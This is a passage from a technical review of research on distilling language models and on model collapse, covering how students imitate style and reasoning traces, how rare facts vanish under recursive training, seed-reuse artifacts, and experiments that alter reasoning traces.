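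Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*. They shuffled examples of models using software tools so that each answer followed the wrong question, then briefly trained a model on them. Some tokens still became easier to predict. They classed these as boilerplate, since the model could predict them without the right question. When they trained 8B Llama models in the ordinary way, the remaining tokens, which they call reasoning tokens, kept a higher loss than the boilerplate. This supports the order in the worked example, where the model learns style before content, though tool use is far more formulaic than most writing.

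*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared three fine-tuned 7B chat models, one of them Vicuna, with their base models. The fine-tuned models answered 1,000 prompts, and the researchers checked how highly the base model ranked each token the tuned model had chosen. Only 5% to 7% of the chosen tokens were outside the base model's top three. Most of these were words such as "However" and "Here", while the base model usually ranked the same names and figures first. The researchers also wrote a fixed prompt with three example answers in an assistant's style. With this prompt, some base models matched or beat fine-tuned ones without further training.

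The low percentage is weak evidence by itself, because a student that had changed every fact in the example and none of the wording would also have shifted only three of 60 tokens, or 5%. Which tokens shifted is more informative, though some evidence weighs against generalizing from that finding. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) cites later work in which models kept improving as developers added more data after pretraining, which suggests that such training can change more than style.

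Gudibande and colleagues also give a reason to think that imitation may do harm. If the teacher's answer contains a fact the student has not learned, such as the year of an event, the student can learn from that example to state a specific year without hedging, but not how to get similar facts right. Training on the answers of a more knowledgeable model may therefore teach a student to guess, and its hallucinations would sound as authoritative as its correct answers.

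### Targeted imitation and stronger base models

If a model learns style first only because style repeats, it should learn content next. In the example, the three content tokens account for 5% of the loss at the start and 38% once the model has learned the style. Suppose further training raises the probability of each content token from 0.3 to 0.6 and changes nothing else. The loss falls only from 0.16 to 0.13, but the chance of getting all three right rises from 2.7% to 21.6%. More training data on the same subject should therefore help, even if more data on all subjects does not.

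Training on imitation data for a specific task does help. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers modeled on Natural Questions, then trained the LLaMA models on those instead of the broad mix. The 7B model's score rose from 17% to 22%. The 13B model's rose from 20% to 27%, closing 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. The answers in this set are a few words long, such as a singer's name or a year, so style contributes almost nothing to the training loss.

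These 6,000 questions can have covered only a small part of the facts in the test, so the training probably made the student models better at finding facts they had already stored and giving them as short answers. Gudibande and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to train a model to extract its own knowledge. If so, targeted imitation shows that a student can copy more than style, but is still consistent with the claim that the student's knowledge comes from pretraining.

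Results on news summaries support the same conclusion. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Targeted imitation raised the 7B model's score from 22.1 to 29.2, and broad imitation raised it to 28.7. The researchers call the gain from broad imitation slight, which hardly fits the 7B figures. For the 13B model, broad imitation gave about half the gain of targeted imitation. The article supplies the facts for a summary, so a student model that has learned what a good summary looks like can do well without knowing anything new. Broad imitation seems to fail mainly where the student has to supply the content itself.

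If knowledge comes from pretraining, a better base model should help more than additional ChatGPT answers, and the researchers found that it did. Crowdworkers' ratings soon stopped rising with more imitation data, but both ratings and test accuracy kept rising with the size of the base model. After broad imitation, for instance, the 13B model scored 15% on Natural Questions and the 7B model scored 10%. The comparison is flawed for the smallest model, which was the older GPT-2 and differs from LLaMA in much more than size. It also covers only one way of imitating. The researchers note that they collected the data with simple methods and didn't use reinforcement learning.

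### Imitating a reasoning model's doubts

When developers began to distill reasoning traces, student models had a new kind of writing to copy. In a trace, a reasoning model often writes "wait", notes that a result may be wrong and tries another method. These moves recur across traces, so by the argument above a student model should quickly learn to copy them, whether or not it can use them to find a mistake.

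Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Marco-o1 v2* that some small student models copied the style of long reasoning without its substance, which they call "formalistic long-time thinking". One student, asked to translate a Chinese greeting, wrote a passable English version, declared it incorrect, analyzed the greeting's parts, then wrote more passable versions and never settled on one. Another, asked to describe a degree in computer science without using the words "computer" or "science", kept proposing alternatives and never gave an answer. A third, working on a probability problem, kept repeating half a sentence about circular arrangements.

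Yin and colleagues trained four small models on Sky-T1, a set of traces distilled from the reasoning model QwQ. Their results are stronger evidence against imitation than the 2023 measurements, because these models were trained on reasoning and still did not reason better. The table shows scores for three of the four models before and after training.

| Student | MATH (competition problems) | Blocksworld (planning) | Following English instructions |
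| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0 → 44.0 | 10.0 → 2.0 | 76.2 → 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 → 61.6 | 10.6 → 0.4 | 72.8 → 24.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.0 → 19.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 47.8 → 10.0 |

In the same experiments, Yin and colleagues built a second training set in which ordinary models wrote the steps, including reflection and double-checking. The researchers kept only the paths that led to a right answer. Training on this set raised Llama-3.1-8B to 51.4 on MATH and left its instruction following at 76.6. Small students can therefore learn from text full of reflection. The Sky-T1 traces were a bad match for them, perhaps because the traces were too long or too difficult.

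Imitation alone did not cause the most extreme cases of endless reflection, either. After supervised fine-tuning on the second set, the 8B model failed to give an answer on 5.4% of MATH problems and 1.8% of planning problems. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and these rates rose to 31.8% and 93.6%. When they later added the ordinary fine-tuning loss back, the rate on planning problems fell from 47.4% to 9.0%, so imitating good examples limited the endless reflection. Yin and colleagues do not report these rates for the Sky-T1 students, so it is unclear how much of the drop in the table comes from missing answers.

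Some of the ineffective checks that student models write may also be accurate copies of what their teachers do. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined large reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, both often used as teachers. When these models checked an answer they had just given, they mostly repeated their earlier reasoning and added little that could expose an error.

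On the other side, *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) found that two students distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reflected more often than other models and that their reflection, unlike that of the others, was associated with higher accuracy. The study identified reflection by searching for phrases such as "check again", which cannot distinguish a real correction from a figure of speech. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar list of phrases, in which "wait" alone accounts for 87% of the matches in the reversal category. The paper treats the count as a surface measure and uses it only to compare conditions, because the list has not yet been checked against hand-made labels.

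Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, measured how long models reasoned about each problem, rather than counting phrases, and compared this with how long people took. (The first Chinese expression refers to someone who copies another city's way of walking and forgets his own.) The correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1. For six students distilled from it, the average was 0.34, down from 0.53 before distillation. The students had learned to write about as much as the teacher overall, but not to reserve longer reasoning for the problems that people find hard.

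The students spread their effort differently from people, but this is a weak sign of bad reasoning, since their average accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.0%, and their accuracy on syllogisms from 83.9% to 96.4%. Fine-tuning also changes a student much less on tokens it already predicts well than on tokens it doesn't, so Hu and colleagues are not quite right to blame it for giving "identical updates" to filler words and decisive steps.

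Style tokens and content tokens are also harder to tell apart in reasoning traces. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, had DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematical problems, kept only traces with correct answers, and trained student models on the traces from one or the other. After training on the R1 traces, about 75% of tokens had a loss below 0.1, which means the student gave them a probability above 0.9. The tokens that stayed hard to predict were mostly words like "Perhaps", "Another" and "Thus", while the easy ones included routine arithmetic. A count of style words would treat "Another" in a trace the same as "However" in a chat answer, although "However" is only stylistic there and "Another" can commit the student to abandoning one approach and starting a new one.

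Their main finding supports the older warning about loss. Students trained on R1's traces reached a much lower loss than those trained on gpt-oss-120b's (0.2 to 0.3, against about 0.6), but they solved fewer problems. They also picked up R1's habit of jumping from idea to idea without following any of them far.

### What later distillation has overtaken

The claim that imitation does not improve problem solving no longer holds. In 2023, a 13B model trained to imitate ChatGPT did not improve even at school arithmetic. But Yin and colleagues cite a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs that solved 55.5% of problems from AIME, a hard American school competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4. Li and colleagues' 7B student models scored 52% and 65% on the 2024 AIME.

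More data is part of the reason, as recent sets of traces contain billions of tokens where Gudibande and colleagues had 150 million. It cannot be the whole reason, because small datasets have also worked. Hu, Lu and colleagues, in *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, report notable gains from fewer than 920 examples, and Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, raised a 7B mathematics model's average score from 37.8 to 64.0 with ten examples. Since 2023, the training text had also begun to show the working as well as the answer, and the base models had seen far more mathematics. Yang and colleagues argue that their student model learned a format and no new mathematics. If they are right, a weaker form of the older view still holds, in which the base model already had the ability and imitation brought it out.

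The importance of the base model has held up better. Li and colleagues trained three models on the same R1 traces, and their average scores over five mathematics tests were 29.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 71.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. But the choice of teacher mattered about as much for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 50.5% when it learned from gpt-oss-120b's answers to the same problems. The 2023 comparison could not show how much different text might help, because it compared a better base model only with more text from one teacher.

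These results give no new reason to trust the crowdworkers' ratings, because the progress was measured with answer keys. The gains are also in mathematics, where a student model can work out much of what it needs, so they don't settle whether imitation still makes a model lose factual knowledge, as it seemed to on Natural Questions.

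## The case that repeated training on model text loses facts before fluency

One round of imitation lowered the LLaMA students' scores on factual questions, though perhaps only because they became worse at giving short answers. The second view is that over many rounds, with each model training on text the previous one wrote, rare facts will disappear early and fluent writing will last much longer.

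The general effect is known as model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages. In the early stage, a model loses information about rare cases. In the late stage, its output hardly resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They attribute collapse to three errors that build up over the generations. Statistical error arises because any finite sample leaves some things out. Expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data, as a single bell curve cannot represent data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, which can miss the best fit even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Shumailov and colleagues consider statistical error the main one, and it alone is enough to remove rare facts.

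### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose that a training set of M sentences gives the date of a particular treaty once. A model that copies the frequencies exactly will give the date in one sentence out of M on average. If it then writes M sentences for the next model, the probability that none of them contains the date is

(1 − 1/M)ᴹ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

for any large M. The new text may also contain the date two or three times, which gives it a better chance in the next round. Let qₙ be the probability that the date has disappeared after n generations. The number of copies in the first synthetic text roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the date is gone n generations later only if the descendants of every copy have died out. Averaging over the number of copies gives

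qₙ₊₁ = e^(qₙ − 1), with q₀ = 0.

The first five values of qₙ are 0.37, 0.53, 0.63, 0.69 and 0.73, so the probability that the date is gone after five generations is about 0.73. A fact that the original text states k times is lost only if all k lines of copies die out, which has probability qₙ to the power k.

| Mentions in the original text | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
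| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never | practically never |

Common grammatical patterns occur far more than 100 times in any sizable training set, so sampling alone won't remove them. The models would still write as fluently about treaties and their dates, but they would cover fewer treaties. The total number of mentions of dates would stay the same on average, because the 27% of once-mentioned facts that survive five generations would have an average of 3.7 mentions each.

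This result does not depend on the size of the training set. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) use the same model of copying to play down the danger. They show that the time until total collapse, when only one item is left, grows with the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. That may be right for total collapse, but a fact that appears once in a quadrillion tokens still has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first copy. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect models to lose rare data, though they consider it unclear how much and how fast.

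Real models do not copy word frequencies exactly. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested how far the sampling argument still holds. It started with trigram models, which choose each word mainly from counts of what followed the previous two words. Over 12 generations of training on their own output, models that began with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* lost 80% of their rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent). A calculation using only word frequencies and chance predicted the share of rare words remaining to within 0.03 at every generation.

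The calculation overestimated the loss for OPT-125m, a small pretrained model from Meta. Le fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text and then on its own output, starting each generation from the original pretrained weights. After ten generations the text still had 59% of its rare words, whereas sampling alone would have left 33%. The pretrained weights probably restored some words that had dropped out of the training text. The percentages in the table therefore apply best to facts that a model can learn only from the synthetic text.

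### What trained models lose

Shumailov and colleagues had also fine-tuned OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had the model continue each block of 64 tokens with 64 more, then trained the next model on these continuations. They measured perplexity on human text, so a high value here means that the model predicts human writing badly. Perplexity rose over the generations, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data.

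The study also shows how successive models continued a passage about medieval church towers. The first model, trained only on real articles, wrote fluently about architecture but dated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. By the ninth generation, the model was listing jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Factual errors were therefore present before any training on synthetic text, and since the study did not count them, it cannot show whether they became more common before the writing got worse.

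Researchers disagree about whether this experiment shows collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in error, error that grows without limit, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. In their reading, perplexity leveled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, and the result counts as collapse only because later models wrote text that the first never would have. The claim that models lose facts before fluency is mainly about lost rare data and invented data, so evidence that average error stays bounded does not refute it.

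Le tested factual recall directly with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities. The training text mentioned the 200 best-known people hundreds of times and the 1,000 least-known about once each. Le trained OPT-125m on a mix of fresh text and the previous model's output for ten generations, then asked the model where each person lived. The table shows average accuracy over the last five generations.

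| Fresh text in each generation | Each model starts from the pretrained weights | Each model continues from the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
| 50% | 32% | 81% |

With entirely fresh text, accuracy was 55%. Models retrained from scratch each generation lost most of this knowledge when 70% or more of their text was synthetic, while their accuracy on the best-known people barely fell. This is good evidence that rare facts are lost first. But models that kept their weights between generations exceeded 55% accuracy when at least 30% of the text was fresh, because they added new facts to those already stored.

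When the facts changed, the models that kept their weights gave more outdated answers than the models that started over. With 30% fresh text and 40% of the people moving in each generation, they gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for the models that started over. Le did not measure fluency in this experiment. In another, on abstracts of research papers, loss was 0.48 higher on rare words and 0.21 higher on frequent words than for a model trained on fresh text.

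### Confident wrong answers

*Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the second view because it measured factual answers and fluency in the same models. The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter chat model from Google, and 8,000 passages of 64 tokens from WikiText-2. In each generation, the current model continued some of the passages, and the next model trained briefly on text in which these continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% and real passages made up the rest. The researchers then tested the models on 100 questions in each of five subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test: global facts, world religions, and high-school geography, US history and world history. They measured fluency by perplexity, the variety of words and a classifier that recognizes gibberish.

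They describe three stages. In the first, the model answers accurately. In the second, which they call knowledge collapse, it gives wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence. In the third, it stops following instructions, its output becomes incoherent and its accuracy falls to 28% or less, close to guessing. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, a 2025 paper, instead uses "knowledge collapse" to mean a continuous narrowing of ideas.

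The second stage began late with 25% synthetic text and about midway with 50%. On a US history question about what the Spanish wanted in America, the 25% model answered correctly in the fourth generation and wrongly from the sixth, with a probability above 0.93 each time. The 50% model was already wrong in the fourth generation, and by then the model trained entirely on synthetic text produced only fragments such as "a brutal and brutal spectacle".

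Facts failed before fluency mainly in the runs that still included real text. Fluency declined in those runs too, as the gibberish classifier's scores got worse at every synthetic share. According to the paper's main text, the model in the fully synthetic run passed through the confidently wrong stage, but according to the appendix, it skipped that stage and lost facts and fluency together. In *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026), a related warning sign was that the models' predictions became less varied well before standard validation measures changed.

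The wording of the questions made a large difference. Keisha and colleagues put the US history questions to the 50% models in three formats over ten generations. Accuracy averaged 72% when the prompt asked for a short answer, 58% with ordinary lettered options and 41% when three solved examples came first. It fell to about chance in generations 8, 7 and 6 respectively. A model that fails with one format and succeeds with another has not lost the fact, so some of the decline must be trouble with the task. (The statistics for this comparison are also inconsistent. Averages that far apart imply about 18 times as much variation between formats as the paper's variance table lists.)

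The "short answer" questions were actually multiple-choice, which weakens the claim that the models lost facts. The appendix says the options were removed to test recall, but the example prompts still list all four answer texts and leave out only the letters. This is why the researchers compare accuracy with a guessing rate of 25%. A model that came to favor the first option would lose accuracy without forgetting anything. The question about the Spanish also came with a historical passage about Hernando Cortés, so a wrong answer may show poor reading rather than a lost fact.

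The appendix also defines the synthetic share in two conflicting ways. One passage agrees with the main text, but another uses the same number for the share of *real* passages. The definitions are equivalent at 50%, but the second would turn the 25% run into a 75% run. The main text is probably right, because under the other definition the run that ended in gibberish would have contained no synthetic text. All three runs should also start from the same unmodified model, yet two start with the right answer to the Spanish question and the third with a wrong one. Finally, the experiment covers only one small model, and there is no good reason to assume that a much larger one would reach each stage at the same point.

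Keisha and colleagues found that collapse slowed when the training text matched the test. They repeated the training on WikiText passages about world religions, then asked the world religions questions. Accuracy fell by 0.00054 per generation, compared with 0.00837 for general text. Over 15 generations, that is a loss of about 0.8 questions out of 100, compared with 12.6. They present this as a 15-fold improvement, but losing one more question with the religion passages would have reduced the ratio to about 7, so the gap of roughly 12 questions is more useful.

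Even that gap is uncertain. The statistical test seems to rest on one run of each kind and to treat 16 successive generations as separate data points, although each depends on the one before. The researchers also report filling 8,000 training blocks from 100 selected segments of about the same length as a block, so either the training text repeated each segment about 80 times or the description is incomplete. They tested the models only on the subject used in training, so the models may have lost facts about other subjects.

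### Keeping the original data

The fully synthetic experiments discard the human text after one generation, which developers rarely do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it, using models of 9 million to 125 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each new model trained either on the previous model's stories alone or on every story so far, original and synthetic. Test loss rose from one generation to the next when new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added. The larger amount of data explains only part of the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the stories with an equally large synthetic set.

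"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" proves that, for linear models, error grows without limit when each generation's data replaces the previous data, but stays bounded when the new data is added to the old. Under replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error. Under accumulation, generation i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

In the treaty example, accumulation guarantees that the date stays in the training data, but not that it stays prominent. If nobody has repeated it yet, the expected number of mentions in successive synthetic texts is 1, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, because the original sentence makes up a smaller and smaller part of the whole. The probability that five generations pass without a single repetition is

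e^−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 0.10.

After five generations, about a tenth of the facts that started with one mention would still have only one, in a training set six times as large. Models learn rarely mentioned facts poorly, so they could lose some of these in practice.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues measured loss, not factual accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written their "original" stories. But another of their experiments suggests that accumulation protects common features better than rare ones. Image models trained on accumulated pictures of faces still varied major features such as gender, but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses and accessories.

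Later theory has made the conditions for collapse more precise. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero, and constructs artificial cases without those assumptions in which collapse is arbitrarily fast. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) shows that giving real data extra weight works better than simply pooling it with synthetic data. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* (ICML 2026) compares schedules for mixing real data into each generation. When each model fits a bell curve to the previous model's output, a constant share of real data works better than a declining share with the same total, and the declining share eventually fails. This seems to contradict the results on accumulation, where the real share also declines. Accumulation probably works because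 it also keeps the early synthetic data, which are closest to the original.

This theory does not imply that synthetic text is harmful in itself. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained only on synthetic text can avoid collapse if the model that generated the text learns only from stable data. This is roughly the situation in one-step distillation from a stronger teacher.

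A more realistic test is continued pretraining, in which an existing model trains further on large amounts of general text. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, introduced collapsebench, a 2026 framework for standardizing such experiments. They found that accuracy fell consistently over repeated rounds when the synthetic share of the text was high, and that realistic curation prevented only part of the decline.

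### Reused random seeds

The software that generates the text can also make collapse look faster than it is. A model picks each token by a random draw, and researchers often fix the seed, the number that determines the draws, to make an experiment exactly repeatable. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives every prompt in a batch the same draws if the batch has a single seed. A word favored by the draw at the twentieth position then appears there in many unrelated texts. The next model trains on those texts and gives the word a higher probability. If the researcher reuses the seed, the same draw favors the word again, and it spreads further.

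Liu and Han measured the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. This share had been at least 0.98 at the start in every case.

| Same seed for the whole batch | Same seed in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

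Only the combination destroyed the variety of the text within three generations. When every prompt had its own seed, five of eight models changed slowly, much as the theory of accumulating error suggests. The other three, Granite-3.3-2B and two Qwen models, became incoherent within three generations. Liu and Han did not test factual knowledge, but these three results are evidence against the expectation that fluency lasts.

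Replayed draws cannot explain the original result, because Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and makes no random draws. Le's trigram results also seem unaffected by replay, because they match a calculation that assumes independent draws. Replay was probably not the main cause in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment either. There, the replaced data did more damage at a low temperature, which makes models choose likely tokens more often, whereas Liu and Han saw no rapid loss when they lowered the temperature to 0.7.

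A sampling artifact is harder to rule out in Keisha and colleagues' experiment. They fixed the random seeds when generating text and do not name the program they used. If it used the same random draws for every prompt in a batch, that could account for some of the narrowing in vocabulary. Separate draws for each prompt would have avoided the problem. A simple check is whether continuations of unrelated passages share their opening words unusually often.

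Liu and Han found the problem in one published study of collapse, by Kazdan and colleagues (2025), which sent 64 identical prompts at a time with one seed. In one round of the study's released data, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not establish how much the repetition changed the study's conclusions, and they did not audit any other studies.

### Checking text before reuse

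Developers can also filter synthetic text before training on it. *Beyond Model Collapse* observes that people and machines can recognize a good example more easily than they can produce one, and studies when such checking prevents collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* similarly concludes that an outside verifier, either a person or a better model, can prevent collapse because it adds information that the model lacks.

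Even a perfect verifier, which rejects every wrong date, cannot restore a date that no sentence contains. In the treaty example, the chance of losing the date in one round therefore stays at 37% unless the developer also generates more text. Tripling the text raises the expected number of mentions to three and lowers that chance to 5%, provided that the filter keeps the sentences that mention the date.

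Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that under certain conditions, filtering text by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse without an outside verifier, even when all the training data is synthetic. The confidence has to be related to the text's quality, since discarding text at random doesn't improve what remains. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had models check their own answers on two multiple-choice tests and found that the usefulness of the check varied sharply with the task and the model. In Keisha and colleagues' example, the model gave its wrong answers a probability above 0.93, so a confidence filter would have kept them.

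Confidence filters may also discard the rare material most at risk. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output that the model considered most likely, only 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% when a random half was kept. This does not contradict the proof, because likelihood is only one possible measure of confidence. Outside verifiers can have a similar bias. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that selection becomes skewed when each verifier has seen only a small, unrepresentative part of the real data, as might happen among hospitals that cannot share records.

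Le also tried the opposite filter with the trigram models, one that favored rare words. It preserved about half of the rare words, compared with a fifth without a filter, but the models became worse at predicting human text because the filter also kept the errors around those words.

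## The case that the form of reasoning carries the ability

Developers who distill reasoning traces usually discard those that end in a wrong answer. According to the third view, this filter matters less than one would expect, because a student mainly learns to organize a solution by breaking the problem into parts, sustaining a long argument, checking it and backtracking when something fails. The faulty solution to the counting problem ends in 37, but its plan is right. A student that learns the plan, and already knows that the numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are the multiples of 12, can use it to reach the correct answer, 33.

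Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) give the most recent version of this view in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematical problems. They then sorted the 48,000 solutions by whether the final answer was correct, and trained student models on either the right ones or the wrong ones. On mathematics tests, students trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on right solutions. On tests of general reasoning, science and coding, the average difference was about one point. The wrong set was 16% larger and presumably contained a larger share of hard problems, so the comparison may slightly favour it.

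### Altering the traces

The best-known evidence comes from Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. They first trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, which raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.7% to 56.7%. To find out what the model had learned from such text, they took 4,618 mathematical traces by QwQ and trained fresh copies of the student on different alterations of them. The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics tests. (The paper lists an average of 56.7 for the untrained student, but the four scores it gives average 54.2.)

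| Training text | How the researchers made it | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Untrained student | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | Kept QwQ's traces that reached the right answer | 66.3 |
| Wrong answers | Used the same number of traces that reached a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits corrupted | Replaced digits in correct traces with random ones | 62.0 |
| All digits corrupted | Did the same to every digit | 2.7 |
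| Keywords removed | Removed all phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again" | 63.0 |
| Shuffled steps | Put the steps of each trace in random order | 56.1 |
| Deleted steps | Deleted every step and kept only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| Inserted steps | Replaced every step with a random one from other correct traces | 44.5 |

For the last three alterations, a language model split each trace into steps at every self-check, backtrack or change of direction. The researchers did not alter the written-up solution after each trace.

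Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content hardly does. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered average accuracy by only 3.2 points compared with correct traces. That small drop is less certain than it looks, because the AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average, and three of those problems account for 2.5 of the points lost. Training on shuffled traces lowered accuracy by at least 7 points on all four tests.

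The result for digits says less about content than it seems to. Suppose that 70% of the digits in the training text are random. At any position, the original digit then appears with probability

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and each of the other nine digits appears with probability 0.07. The right digit is still five times as likely as any wrong one, so a student that writes the most probable digit will usually calculate correctly. When every digit is random, all ten have a probability of 0.1 and the student has nothing to learn from. That would explain why accuracy barely falls up to 70% and then drops to 2.7%. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of examples, which doesn't mean that a student would also tolerate the same error repeated thousands of times.

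The amount of alteration matters for structure too. When the researchers shuffled, deleted or replaced only a third of the steps, accuracy was between 62.3 and 63.7, about the same as with 70% of the digits corrupted. Altering structure also alters content in the sense used here, because shuffled steps no longer follow from the ones before them. The students seem to need steps that connect, which is as much a matter of logic as of form. The version published in November 2025, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, drops "Structure, not content, is what matters!" from the title but keeps the main finding.

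Surface words alone are not enough to improve accuracy. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted 67% of the steps from the training examples, the student used reasoning keywords 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote nine times as many tokens. (The counts in their appendix imply an even larger rise in keywords, from almost none to between 20 and 90 per response.) Yet its accuracy was 53.5, slightly lower than before training. After training on fully shuffled steps, the student began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

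The keywords don't seem necessary either, since removing them all lowered the score by only 3.3 points. The traces still contained the checks and changes of approach that the words had introduced. Using self-distillation to remove a model's expressions of uncertainty is a different case, which belongs with the fourth view.

### Traces written to a template

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, tried to reproduce the form of R1's traces with a model that had no special training in reasoning. They searched about 17,000 successful R1 traces for "pivots", phrases that mark a change of direction, and sorted them into four types:

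- realizing a mistake ("Wait")
- checking a result ("Let me check")
- trying another approach ("What if")
- combining ideas ("Now I see how")

About 96% of the traces contained at least three types. The researchers then wrote a prompt that told GPT-4o to restate the problem, explore, verify and combine the results, using pivots to move between stages. GPT-4o had up to five tries at each question, and the researchers kept its first correct answer. This gave them 18,242 template traces, which they compared with an equal number from R1.

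They also made a version in which GPT-4o-mini replaced each final answer with a similar but wrong one. Another version had questions and answers but no traces. The table gives scores on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Student and test | Untrained | R1 traces | Template traces | Template traces, wrong answers | Answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH500 | 36.4 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 40.6 |
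| Ministral 8B, MATH500 | 52.8 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 62.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MATH500 | 76.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.2 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPQA | 26.3 | 31.3 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 26.9 |
| Ministral 8B, GPQA | 28.8 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, GPQA | 49.0 | 56.1 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 49.8 |

On MATH500, the template traces gave the two smaller students about 90% of the improvement they got from R1's traces, and gave Qwen a little over half. Two of the students also did much better on the AIME than their teacher, GPT-4o. With the same template, GPT-4o solved 16.7% of the problems, Ministral 33.3% and Qwen 46.7%. Keeping only correct answers made the training text better than GPT-4o's usual work, but it is hard to see how the students could have copied so much ability from a model that lacked it. More likely, they learned from the traces to work longer and check more, and solved the problems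 with mathematical ability they already had.

The experiment can't show how much the pivots contributed, because it has no group trained on GPT-4o's ordinary step-by-step solutions. The title is also misleading in this report's terms. The template asked GPT-4o to test its results and consider alternatives, so the students copied structure as well as style.

Wrong answers did more damage here than in Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment. They removed between 48% and 59% of the template's benefit on MATH500, although, as Lippmann and Yang point out, the body of each trace still contained correct reasoning. A likely reason is that the false answers no longer followed from the traces. Every example in the student's training data had this mismatch, such as reasoning that reaches 33 followed by an answer of 37. QwQ's wrong answers, by contrast, resulted from the reasoning before them.

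### Right steps behind wrong answers

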